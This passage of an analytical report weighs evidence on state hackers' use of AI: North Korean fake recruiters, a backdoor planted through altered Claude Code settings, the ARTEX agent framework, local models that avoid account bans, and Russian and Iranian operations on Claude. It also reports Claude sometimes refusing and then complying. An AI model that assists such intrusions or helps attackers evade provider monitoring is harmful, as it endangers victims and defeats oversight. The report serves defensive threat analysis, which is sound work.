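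The evidence for the deepfake is the victim's impression. Mandiant could not recover forensic evidence that the attackers had used AI in this call. Inman and Hernandez cite a similar, publicly reported incident, but they write that deepfakes were only "allegedly" used there too. The attackers could instead have played a recording of the real executive, perhaps from an earlier call, a conference talk or one of the many interviews that chief executives of cryptocurrency companies give. A victim who later learns that the meeting was fake may remember an ordinary recording as a deepfake.

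Even if the video was a deepfake, it may not have mattered much. The victim had already had a friendly conversation with someone using a real executive's account, and had agreed to the meeting before seeing any video. Because of the supposed sound problem, the fake chief executive may not have had to hold a conversation. A deepfake that can answer questions convincingly would be much stronger evidence of uplift than a short silent clip.

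The attackers installed seven kinds of malware on this one computer, including six that Mandiant had not been tracking. Mandiant concluded that they wanted to steal cryptocurrency and to use the victim's identity and data to approach other people. This may be how the group gets accounts like the one it used here. If so, what it steals from each victim would make its next approach more convincing, with or without a good image generator.

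Inman and Hernandez are inconsistent about how skilled the group is. They write that useless leftovers in one program reveal "a lack of technical proficiency" among some of its developers, but elsewhere that the way this program works with another one highlights the group's technical proficiency. Both could be true of a team with some good programmers and some bad ones. The leftovers could also come from AI-written code that nobody cleaned up, but humans leave plenty of them too, and Inman and Hernandez don't suggest that AI wrote the malware.

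Microsoft's evidence is slightly more suggestive. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft thinks Sapphire Sleet likely used AI in an August 2026 compromise of software written in Rust, and that the malware was a marked improvement on the group's earlier tools. If Sapphire Sleet is UNC1069, its malware improved within about six months of Mandiant's criticism. AI is a plausible reason, but the group could also have assigned the work to one of its better programmers or borrowed code from another North Korean team.

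### How the group used its victims' Claude Code

Google's latest finding, published on 16 November 2026 in the update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, concerns several break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that the group used fake recruiter profiles and fake video-call services, then persuaded targets to run a supposed technical fix, as in the Mandiant case.

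Google thinks language models likely wrote some of the code behind this fix. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*, Google also found that the recruiters' profile pictures were recognisably AI-generated. Only bad fakes are recognisable, so Google may have missed better ones. The pictures also suggest that quality wasn't very important, since some targets went along with the recruiters even though Google's analysts could tell the pictures were fake.

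The group then got into the companies' internal code repositories and changed the settings that control what Claude Code does in a project. When a developer next started Claude Code in that project, it downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a computer.

CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) says the group tampered with Claude Code after it had first got into the companies, so Claude Code was not how it got in. The group had already deceived at least one person at each company with a fake recruiter. It probably changed the settings to reach that person's colleagues through code they trusted, as Coral Sleet may have done with private repositories.

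Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports Google's view that this is an evolution in how North Korea uses generative AI as a weapon. That seems a fair description of the group's tactics, but nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude wrote the backdoor or that anybody talked it into doing something harmful. The download happened automatically when Claude Code started, apparently before the developer had asked for anything. The model therefore had no request to refuse, and training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably would not have helped.

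The group benefited from Claude Code's popularity among developers and hardly at all from the model's capability. A weaker assistant with the same settings and as many users would have been just as useful to the group. Attackers have similarly abused other developer tools that start automatically, but coding assistants are unusually attractive because developers often let them read and change a lot of code and run programs.

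The altered settings are poor evidence that AI made the attackers more capable, but they do suggest that companies give attackers one more thing to tamper with when they adopt a new AI tool.

### What banning accounts can stop

A provider can ban an account only if the attacker depends on it. The published cases differ a lot in this respect:

| What the group did | Evidence that AI was involved | Whose account or tool | Could a ban stop it? |
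|---|---|---|---|
| Research, lures and attempted theft code (reported November 2025) | Google's view of Gemini use | The group's | Yes, but only on Gemini |
| Apparent deepfake of a chief executive (February 2026) | The victim's impression | Unknown | Only if a provider ran the tool and noticed |
| Recruiter pictures and code for the fake fix (November 2026) | Google's assessment of the pictures and code | Unknown | Only if a provider ran the tool and noticed |
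| Altered Claude Code settings (November 2026) | The altered settings | The victims' | No |

When UNC1069 used Gemini, Google could end the group's access. The group would then at least have had to open new accounts, with Google or another provider, and risk detection again.

UNC1069 didn't need a Claude account to alter a victim's settings, so Anthropic's ways of recognising North Korean customers don't work against this method. Looking at the accounts involved, Anthropic would have seen a real cryptocurrency company whose employees were doing their jobs. The backdoor went from the attackers to the developer's computer, so the conversations with Claude may have contained no trace of it. Banning the company would have stopped further downloads through Claude Code, but it would have punished the victim and left any backdoor already on a computer in place.

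In the same update, Cornelißen reports, Google separately described attackers exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, software that connects a company's programs to AI models, to take over other people's access to those models. These attackers send requests to a model, so the provider has something to detect. But the requests arrive under a genuine customer's name, so the provider has to block the attackers while keeping the customer's access, which it can do by cancelling the stolen credentials and issuing new ones.

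Anthropic could also make tampering harder by having Claude Code ask for permission before acting on changed settings. This would help most when a developer opens a stranger's project. It would help less here, because the project belonged to the developer's own employer and many people would click "yes" without thinking. A clearer warning that showed what had changed and who had changed it might work better, although the change could have come from a colleague's hijacked account.

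Anthropic also can't clean up the victims' projects by itself, because UNC1069 made its changes inside private repositories, and only the companies that own those repositories can find and reverse the changes. In October 2026, by contrast, somebody tampered with the official Claude Code extension on the marketplace for the code editor Cursor. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), a new version replaced the bad one, which protected everyone who downloaded the extension afterwards.

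The companies are therefore in the best position to stop this tampering. They can review changes to an assistant's settings as carefully as changes to code, and restrict who can change the settings. Google and Anthropic can help by telling the companies what to look for. Google seems to have learned about the tampering by investigating the break-ins, which is a good reason for providers and security companies to share evidence even when no provider has an account to ban.

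### Jade Sleet's three fake companies

Jade Sleet, also called TraderTraitor or UNC4899, ran its own fake-recruiter campaign in June 2026. Between 8 and 12 June it impersonated an AI-powered blockchain intelligence company and contacted people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment, IntelFusions reports. It then used two more front companies in the same way. Each had its own web domains, social media profiles and apparent knowledge of its industry.

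Microsoft infers from the speed and breadth of this activity that Jade Sleet used generative AI to learn about its targets and contact more of them. This inference is weaker than the one about Onyx Sleet's phishing files, because Microsoft had those files' creation times. Three fake companies may appear in the same week after months of preparation. Without AI, two people per company could write a website and some profiles in a month, and all the teams could then start sending messages on the same day. Knowing when the group registered the domains and opened the social media accounts would help show how long it prepared.

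Jade Sleet very likely used AI for some of this work. In November 2025 Google reported that the group, under the name PUKCHONG, had also misused AI, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that it had ChatGPT and DeepSeek accounts. A group with that much access is unlikely to have written the marketing copy for three companies by hand. It is harder to tell how much difference AI made. If it let the group run three fake companies instead of one, the group could have contacted roughly three times as many people, but the benefit would be much smaller if the additional people were less likely to reply or had nothing to steal.

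UNC1069 and Jade Sleet both rely on people trusting a recruiter or a business contact. In the published cases, UNC1069 got past the first message to infect computers and then reach colleagues' coding assistants. IntelFusions describes only how Jade Sleet contacts people and doesn't report that anyone was deceived, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group is better at exploiting that trust.

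Microsoft ranks Jade Sleet among the three North Korean groups that use AI most, in the highest of its four stages of adoption, and puts Sapphire Sleet one stage lower. Jade Sleet also steals much more. Mandiant found that UNC1069 had a smaller impact on cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 than UNC4899, which is Jade Sleet. Two groups are too few to show that using more AI leads to larger thefts. A group with more money, staff and technical skill would probably adopt AI faster and steal more anyway.

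### What losses have been tied to these operations

No published loss figure exists for any of these operations. Google reported attempts to produce code for theft in 2025 but no resulting theft. Inman and Hernandez describe what the attackers took from one person's computer and why they probably wanted it, but don't report any missing cryptocurrency. EconoTimes gives no loss for the companies with altered Claude Code settings, and IntelFusions gives none for Jade Sleet's June campaign.

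UNC1069 may still have stolen a lot of money. Mandiant says only that it had a smaller impact than UNC4899, the group behind the Bybit theft. Victims often have good reasons to keep quiet about their losses. Mandiant's cases may also lean towards smaller losses, since a company that notices a break-in early enough to call investigators may manage to protect its money.

The attributions for the large thefts of 2026 don't link them to UNC1069. The head of the exchange Bitget blamed North Korean cybercriminals for a $351.6 million theft in September (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*), but that accusation is too broad to tie the theft to UNC1069. The FBI attributed the Binance theft in October to another group, TraderTraitor.

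Some coverage makes the link to AI look stronger than it is. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports the FBI's attribution of the Binance theft alongside security experts' belief that North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets. These are separate claims, though both are probably true.

Jade Sleet's June campaign could in principle have led to the Binance theft, since the same group was behind both and a thief can keep access to a computer for months before using it. To show this, investigators would need to find that someone who replied to one of the three fake companies gave the group a way into Binance. Even then, they would have to ask whether that person would also have replied to recruiting messages written by a human.

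## AI tools that run outside a provider's view

In August 2026 a South Korean security company reported that Kimsuky, the group that spies on diplomats and North Korea experts, was running language model tools on its own machines. In October Microsoft found two other North Korean groups using ARTEX, a free hacking tool that works with many language models. A provider can't ban a user who has no account, so these findings weaken the claim that bans keep AI away from sanctioned states. But Kimsuky was still using ChatGPT, and nobody has said publicly which model the other two groups used, so it is too early to conclude that North Korean hackers can do without commercial accounts.

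### What Genians found on Kimsuky's servers

The security company Genians spent months studying logs from the servers that the hackers used to control infected computers and announced its findings on 10 August, according to Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities*. The hackers also used these servers to test malware, manage stolen data and try out AI.

Genians found traces showing that the hackers had installed three publicly available programs for running language models on their own computers, and had clearly used at least two. They had set up one of the three to answer questions from a collection of documents, which Genians thinks could include stolen ones. Spies may steal far more than they have time to read, and even a fairly weak model can help them find the right page. But Genians doesn't say what the documents were, and they could have been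 programming manuals.

The hackers had also collected speech-to-text software, which could help them search stolen calls and meetings, though Genians doesn't report that they had transcribed any. Finally, they had gathered components for building AI into their own programs, including agents. Genians takes this as a sign that they were working on a particular tool, but doesn't describe a finished one.

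Much of the remaining evidence is study material, such as Korean blog posts that explain how to add a language model to a program. Genians concludes that the group was still "researching and acquiring the knowledge" it needed, and found no sign that it had trained its own model. This finding is much more modest than some of the coverage suggests. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* describes hackers who had found a way to "supercharge" their activities without alerting AI companies.

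TechRadar also presents secrecy as the reason Kimsuky ran models locally. Genians says only that local models reduce the risk of exposure, which makes them attractive to a state-sponsored group. Secrecy is a plausible motive, but the hackers may also have wanted to save money or have a backup if they lost their accounts.

Genians found a file that listed some of the models but doesn't publish their names. Without the names, it is hard to tell how much the local tools could have helped. A small model on an ordinary computer might be good enough to search documents but useless for writing complicated malware.

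Genians also thinks the group has used AI to write decoy documents since the start of 2026. Two of the decoys had creation times about two weeks apart, each within a minute of 5 a.m., and came from software that produces Word files automatically. As with Onyx Sleet's mass-produced phishing files, this is better evidence of automation than of AI. Another decoy has emoji in its headings, which is a slightly better sign of AI. Genians doesn't connect the decoys to the local models, so the group could have written them with a commercial service.

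### Kimsuky was still using ChatGPT

The logs also recorded one of the hackers pasting a question about Microsoft's antivirus software into ChatGPT. Other records contained the group's work in Cursor, an AI code editor. The group had also collected components for connecting its own programs to OpenAI's commercial models. It had therefore added local tools without giving up hosted ones.

OpenAI could see some of this activity, but probably not the North Korean spellings that helped Genians identify the hackers. The hackers typed their questions in Korean, translated them with Google Translate and gave ChatGPT the English version, so the spellings would have been lost. Genians suggests that they may have expected better answers in English.

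Somebody also typed a request in Korean to search some material carefully for cryptocurrency wallet details, email passwords and other personal data, then translated it into English. Genians thinks it reads like a request to an AI service but could not confirm that anyone submitted it to one. OpenAI would have had a chance to notice the request if it went to ChatGPT, but if it went to a local model, it would be the best evidence so far that the group used its own AI on stolen data.

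### How sure the attribution is

Genians attributes the activity to Kimsuky but doesn't give a confidence level. The evidence that the operators were North Korean is fairly strong. They repeatedly used North Korean words and spellings, and kept those spellings even when correcting what they had typed. Somebody could fake this, but they would have had to do it consistently on their own machines, apparently without expecting anyone to read it. One computer listed its manufacturer as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of tablets and phones, although Genians warns that this doesn't establish what the machine was.

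The evidence that the hackers belong to Kimsuky is weaker, because spelling can show which country they come from but not which group. Genians relies mainly on similarities to earlier campaigns, including a way of disguising files that is identical to one in a 2024 campaign already attributed to Kimsuky. But North Korean groups may share techniques, and the search records were mostly about earning foreign currency, which could fit several groups. Even if Genians has the wrong group, it has found North Korean hackers with their own language model tools.

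### ARTEX and the model behind it

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out most of the steps. A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 and said it was for authorised testing.

According to IntelFusions, Microsoft has seen two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, using ARTEX since late October. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Microsoft named both groups again in November, along with several Chinese groups. As recently as March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) had described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation, held back by unreliability and operational risk.

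Microsoft takes North Korea's quick uptake of ARTEX as a sign that the country will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear, which slightly overstates this case. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates malicious use of ARTEX to August at the latest, so the North Koreans were about two months behind the first attackers, at least as far as Microsoft could see.

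Neither IntelFusions nor Markovic describes what the North Korean groups attacked with ARTEX or whether they succeeded. The best evidence of what it can do comes from other attackers. Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in less than three hours. But Microsoft says ARTEX brings no new attack techniques, and it produces a lot of suspicious traffic. Zorz (2026) explains in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that this traffic may not save the victim, because an intruder who steals data within minutes can be gone before anybody decides to shut the system down.

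ARTEX has no language model of its own. According to the FBI, it works with hosted models such as Claude and GPT and with others such as DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. On the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI thinks attackers chose these because they were capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards against this kind of use.

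Nobody has published which model Onyx Sleet or Pearl Sleet used. DeepSeek is a reasonable guess because it is so common among other attackers, but these two groups could be exceptions. If they used Claude or GPT, Anthropic or OpenAI could see their requests. Those requests would probably reveal much more than an IT worker's, because the framework has to send the model the goal and the result of each step. Even then, a provider might not be able to tell an attack from a legitimate test without knowing whether the target had agreed to it.

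### An open-weight model may still have a host

Vehent (2026), a security engineer, argues in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that account bans don't work against these tools. Vehent points out that AI companies' well-known successes against state hackers all depended on the hackers being customers, whereas attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't need an account. Vehent's main example is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attackers used ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model.

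Vehent is right about attackers who run their own models, but doesn't establish that these attackers did. People can download open-weight models, but DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and many attackers may find it easier to pay for that than to get suitable hardware. North Korea's TraderTraitor, for example, has had DeepSeek accounts. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a different group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which suggests that CrowdStrike considered DeepSeek a commercial service there too.

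CrowdStrike thinks the suspect in the South Korean case may be a 26-year-old in southern China who used Claude Code, from the American provider Anthropic, as well as ARTEX, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). The article doesn't say what the suspect used Claude Code for, but the attacker apparently still wanted an Anthropic product despite having a cheap DeepSeek model.

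Who can notice the misuse depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who could notice | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| On the service of the company that made it | That company | The Kimsuky suspects' use of ChatGPT |
| On another company's service | The company that hosts it | Malware of the Russian group APT28, which queried a Chinese open-weight model through the platform Hugging Face |
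| On a victim's cloud servers | The victim or its cloud company | A China-linked group that Google observed |
| On the attackers' own machines | Nobody, unless investigators get access to the machines or their logs | The Kimsuky suspects' local tools |

The APT28 and Google examples come from Vehent. The APT28 malware used an open-weight model, but Hugging Face could in principle have cut off its access. DeepSeek could also cut off North Korean customers, although OpenAI and Anthropic can't force it to.

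### What a ban still costs the hackers

Bans can't keep North Korea away from AI altogether, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, whatever its developer decides later. The same is true of ARTEX, which its developer withdrew on 8 October. Microsoft observed the two North Korean groups using it from late October. The groups may have saved a copy earlier or found one of the many that still circulate.

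A more modest defence of bans is that they deprive hackers of the best models. Hosted frontier models are still stronger than open-weight models, and Vehent calls the models in the ARTEX attacks "mid-tier". The hackers' behaviour is some evidence that they notice the difference. The people Genians watched could run models locally but still used ChatGPT and Cursor, where they risked detection. They may have done so out of habit or because the local tools were new to them, but they would have had little reason to take the risk if local models had met all their needs.

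The difference matters more for some tasks than others. A weak model can translate a phishing email or search a folder of documents, so a ban would hardly affect a group that only wants help with tasks like these. Vehent similarly argues that the APT28 malware only needed a model good enough to produce working commands. A group that wants help finding unknown flaws in well-defended software would probably lose much more.

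Anyone who runs their own model also has to choose it, maintain the software and find the hardware, which a provider would otherwise do. Large models need expensive processors, which a sanctioned state can't easily buy openly. The study material in Genians's logs suggests that at least some of the hackers were still learning the basics. Free tools also carry risks for the criminals who use them. One circulating copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

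Investigators can still find hackers who run their own AI tools. Genians learned about the local models because the hackers had put them on servers they also used for attacks. There, Genians could see North Korean spellings, failed corrections and a list of running programs, none of which OpenAI would have seen in a ChatGPT conversation. More careful hackers would keep their models on separate machines, which nobody may ever find.

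These drawbacks will probably shrink as open-weight models improve. If those models are eight months behind the best hosted ones, a provider that banned every North Korean user would delay the hackers' access to each new capability by about eight months, plus the time they need to get the model running. The delay could still help a lot if companies used those eight months to fix the flaws that the stronger model can find, but it would do very little against fake recruiters, whose messages were already good enough.

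## Russian and Iranian operations on Claude

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that had automated much of its work with Claude, and an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to gather information for targeting US naval forces. These operators wanted intelligence or military advantage, while North Korea's operators also want money. The report contains no North Korean case, but that is only weak evidence that North Koreans had stopped using Claude. There is good evidence that the Russian campaign happened, because Microsoft (2026) separately investigated part of it. There is little public evidence for the Iranian operation beyond Anthropic's account.

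### What the Russian group was after

Anthropic calls the Russian group GTG-20006. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it has caught misusing AI. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and British governments say Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

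The group's most frequent targets were Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, followed by companies that make military drones or their parts. It was also interested in ministries, embassies and think tanks elsewhere in Europe, and in a few government bodies in Asia and North Africa.

Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, including some that may have appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates this by saying the campaign "hit" more than 20. The scope of the total is also unclear, because Anthropic writes elsewhere that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

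The confirmed thefts are serious enough:

| Victim | What the group took |
|---|---|
| At least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute | Email records |
| At least two makers of drone components | The contents of mailboxes |
| The owner of a drone vision system | The complete software development kit |
| A North African government technology authority | More than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies |
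| WhatsApp users | Conversations in Russian and Ukrainian |

The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It combined guest records with data from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers.

The operators spent several days taking the drone software apart. They recovered the product's design, parts list and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that they used Claude for this. That is probably right, since Anthropic would otherwise have had trouble learning so much about the work, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly say so.

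### What the agents did and what people decided

According to Anthropic, the group used AI at every stage. Its AI agents compiled target lists, set up phishing sites, sent the messages and watched for victims. They also carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some jobs ran unattended on a schedule, including one that copied files from victims' cloud storage. Other agents checked whether security products had recognised the group's malware and rebuilt it if so.

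People chose each target, reviewed what the agents collected, and otherwise mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic therefore puts this group in the middle of its range of autonomy, below some of the criminals and a lone political hacker in the same report. This makes sense because a spy needs particular people's secrets and can't simply pick the easiest targets, as a criminal can.

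Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to detect their tools, which forced the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders" because malware agents now do this rebuilding automatically. But it qualifies the claim with "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often the new version escaped detection. Microsoft says the operators were changing their main malware rapidly, which fits Anthropic's account, though a few good programmers might also work that fast.

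It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic usually writes that the group used "AI" and names Claude only for some tasks. Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so the group may have used ChatGPT as well, though OpenAI could have helped in some other way, such as by searching its records and finding nothing.

### How long the operation ran

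Anthropic gives no start or end date for GTG-20006. Its report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the operation could have begun before or during that period.

Microsoft gives the best dates for these operations. It calls the hotel attackers Storm-2945 and considers them part of Midnight Blizzard. It found that they had been running AI-supported operations since February 2026 and manipulating hotel and similar networks since early May. The attacks were still going on when Microsoft published its findings on 31 July.

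ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) dates the start of the attacks to June, later than Microsoft does, and places them in several US cities and parts of India and Saudi Arabia. ThaiCERT published four days before Microsoft and was relaying other researchers' findings. Microsoft's date is probably more accurate because Microsoft investigated the attacks itself and could see more of them.

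If Storm-2945 and GTG-20006 are the same group, it used AI for at least five months, though it may not have had access to Claude for all of that time. Anthropic knows a lot about the hotel attacks, which suggests that the group still had access around May, when those attacks began.

Anthropic did much worse here than with the North Korean fake-interview campaign, whose four accounts it stopped before anyone sent a prompt. The Russians stole from many organisations before Anthropic intervened. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in the report, but for this one it doesn't say how it found the group, how many accounts it banned or whether the operators came back. The hotel attacks were continuing at the end of July, so the group either still had access to Claude then or could carry on without it.

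### Handbooks for targeting US naval forces

The Iran-linked user, whom Anthropic calls GTG-30005, used Claude to turn public information into targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. The resulting handbooks included names of US personnel from captions on public military photographs, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and websites that exposed naval movements. The user also prepared searches for commercial satellite images and had Claude list known security flaws in equipment used on ships.

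Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists this case first among the most alarming ones, but doesn't mention that the information was public. Claude probably saved the user a lot of reading and sorting, but Iran's navy could have assigned a few officers to do the same work from the same public sources.

Some of the information would also have gone out of date quickly. A ship's position can be useless to an attacker within hours, although its identifier may stay the same for years. To hit a moving ship, Iran would have needed current tracking and a suitable weapon as well as a handbook.

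Anthropic banned the account, developed ways to detect similar misuse and passed what it knew to government authorities. It doesn't say when the work took place, whether the user gave the handbooks to Iran's armed forces or whether anyone acted on them. The timing matters because Iran was at war with the United States and Israel in 2026, as Anthropic mentions elsewhere in the report, and handbooks from before or during the fighting would have been more dangerous than later ones.

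The same account was also used to write software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with mobile phone tracking, and to analyse the membership of a private 244-person Telegram group. This looks more like the work of a software developer with several state customers than of a naval intelligence officer. If so, the handbooks may have been a contractor's sales pitch to the navy rather than an official order.

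### How the aims differ from North Korea's

Other Iranian users in Anthropic's report mostly wanted to monitor or influence people. Two units that Anthropic links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security bodies used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Another Iran-linked user profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Employees of three state propaganda institutions used Claude to plan campaigns at home and abroad.

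In one Russian case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetometers and oxygen systems for aircrew. The manager's briefings described buying through other countries as a way around European trade restrictions. Anthropic mentions one order that had supposedly shipped, but doesn't say whether any of the goods reached Russia.

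The differences probably reflect what each government lacks. Russia and Iran still sell oil, so a programmer's salary is worth little to them, but they have trouble openly buying some military parts. North Korea has far fewer ways to earn foreign currency and has built a workforce that earns it online.

North Korean groups such as Kimsuky and UNC2970 spy too, so the contrast is not complete. Anthropic's report also covers Russian-speaking thieves, but it describes them as ordinary criminals and doesn't connect them to the state. North Korea is unusual in having state employees both spy and steal.

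These aims also affect what outsiders can learn. Companies can trace stolen cryptocurrency, and American courts have added up the wages that went through a laptop farm, but nobody publishes the monetary value of a stolen drone design. If the design helps Russia jam or copy Ukrainian drones a year later, the victims may never learn that the theft was the reason.

Attribution was easier in some of the Iranian cases, however. The propagandists hid their locations when they signed up, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. People who want a model to write a ministry's plans can hardly avoid naming the ministry. In contrast, a North Korean posing as a programmer in Florida has good reason to keep up the pretence with the model too, since the work is supposed to come from that programmer.

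### Why there is no North Korean case

Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't mention North Korea, though the company had described North Korean IT workers using Claude a year earlier. Anthropic may have found more of these workers and left them out as no longer novel, since the report's section on scams and fraud covers only one network of fake dating apps.

The absence is slightly more informative about hacking. Anthropic would probably have wanted to publish a case of a North Korean group running break-ins with agents, as GTG-20006 did, so it may not have found one by August 2026. But it could also have withheld a case to protect an investigation, or found the activity without realising who was behind it.

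A North Korean group could also have used Claude without opening an account that Anthropic could find. Several criminals in the report used access they had stolen from Anthropic's customers, and others sold such access. Anthropic reports no North Korean buyers, but a careful buyer would be hard to identify.

North Koreans may also have moved to other models, since suspected Kimsuky members were using ChatGPT in 2026. The Anthropic report can't show whether such groups had left Claude, had never used it much or still used it.

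### What outsiders can check

The main objection to all these accounts is that only Anthropic can see the conversations. It chooses the cases, decides who was responsible and summarises what Claude did. It also sells Claude, so it could benefit from making the model look powerful.

Experts had raised this problem after Anthropic's November 2025 report on Chinese hackers who automated attacks with Claude. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, they thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated the AI's independence and understated the human role, and some suspected a marketing motive. They mostly doubted how much the AI had done rather than whether the attacks happened.

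Outside evidence on GTG-20006 has the same gap. Microsoft examined the hotel attacks, the malware and the servers behind them, and its findings match Anthropic's in some detail. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service". This is good evidence that both companies were watching the same operation.

Microsoft also says that AI supported a "significant portion" of the group's operations, but its published evidence is thin. It points to tidy, heavily commented code in one program, whose author "might have" used AI. Microsoft may have better evidence that it didn't publish, or it may have relied on what Anthropic and OpenAI told it, in which case its statement about AI would not be independent confirmation.

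There is some disagreement about which Russian agency was responsible, so the link to Russia is stronger than the link to any one agency. CPO Magazine reports that the security company ReliaQuest had described a similar hotel campaign linked to APT28, which belongs to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Microsoft saw the resemblance to APT28's methods but attributed the attacks to the SVR-linked group.

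Microsoft's account doesn't cover the stolen drone software or the North African identity records, so those claims depend on Anthropic's account unless the victims come forward. The naval case has even less support. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports experts' opinions on the danger but doesn't establish what this user did. The authorities Anthropic informed may know more.

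Anthropic could more easily trace what came of the propaganda because propagandists publish their work. It found a post on X by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text from Claude. The post is public, but only Anthropic can show that Claude wrote it.

There are some reasons to trust the report. Anthropic admits to failures, including cases where Claude refused a request and then gave in, or helped throughout. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left these out. Martin writes that security experts have largely applauded the report, and that it includes technical traces other companies can look for in their own systems. Those companies can use the traces to confirm that an attack took place, but not to determine how much of it Claude carried out. Martin also notes that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

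David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and previously founded Meta's threat-disruption team, defended the report. Martin quotes Agranovich's warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody encourages or requires them to. As a competitor's employee, Agranovich has little reason to flatter Anthropic, but Google also publishes threat reports and faces the same criticism.

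Publishing the conversations would expose victims' data and might teach other attackers. Anthropic could instead let an independent auditor read a sample in private and report whether Anthropic's summaries are fair. The auditor could check how much Claude did and how much people decided, which neither Microsoft nor the victims can see.

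## How much AI added to theft and intrusion

Nobody has measured how much any North Korean operation would have got done without AI. An auditor who read the attackers' conversations with a model could find out only how much of the work it did. Judging from the published cases, AI has very probably let North Koreans send more job applications and phishing messages, and it may have let one group study software flaws on a scale that would otherwise have been hard to staff. There is much less reason to think AI explains the amount of money stolen, most of which came from a few very large thefts.

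### Three views of the uplift

In August 2025 Anthropic argued that AI had removed North Korea's shortage of trained workers. That October OpenAI wrote that the groups it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods, and that it had found no new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". In May 2026 Google described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use.

These views conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they could not have found in public sources, and by that test almost no help counts as uplift. The change Anthropic described, in which a model turns a beginner into a passable programmer in a month, would not count, because the beginner could have learned the same things from a textbook.

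OpenAI was also judging 2025 models, so its assessment may have been right at the time but out of date by May 2026. Google itself had seen no breakthrough capability among state hackers as recently as February 2026.

Google's best North Korean example in May was APT45, which Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google thinks this gave the group a stock of attack tools that "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". Apart from Anthropic's claim about the IT workers, this is the strongest published claim that North Koreans used AI to do something they could not realistically have done by hand.

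How impractical the work would have been without AI depends on how many people the group could spare. If the group sent 3,000 prompts and each saved a specialist an hour, one person would have needed about 75 working weeks to do the same work, but a team of 20 could have finished in a month. A state could assemble that team if it wanted the result enough. Google doesn't report that the group used any of these tools against a victim, so the benefit may also have been smaller than the effort suggests.

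The same report contains a better example of a new ability, but it involves criminals with no reported link to North Korea. Google has high confidence that a model helped them find a flaw unknown to the software's maker and develop a way to exploit it. Google also writes that attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. "Industrial-scale" therefore seems to describe the most advanced attackers better than the typical ones.

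### Microsoft's four stages of adoption

In October 2026 Microsoft ranked the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. IntelFusions gives the placements:

| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
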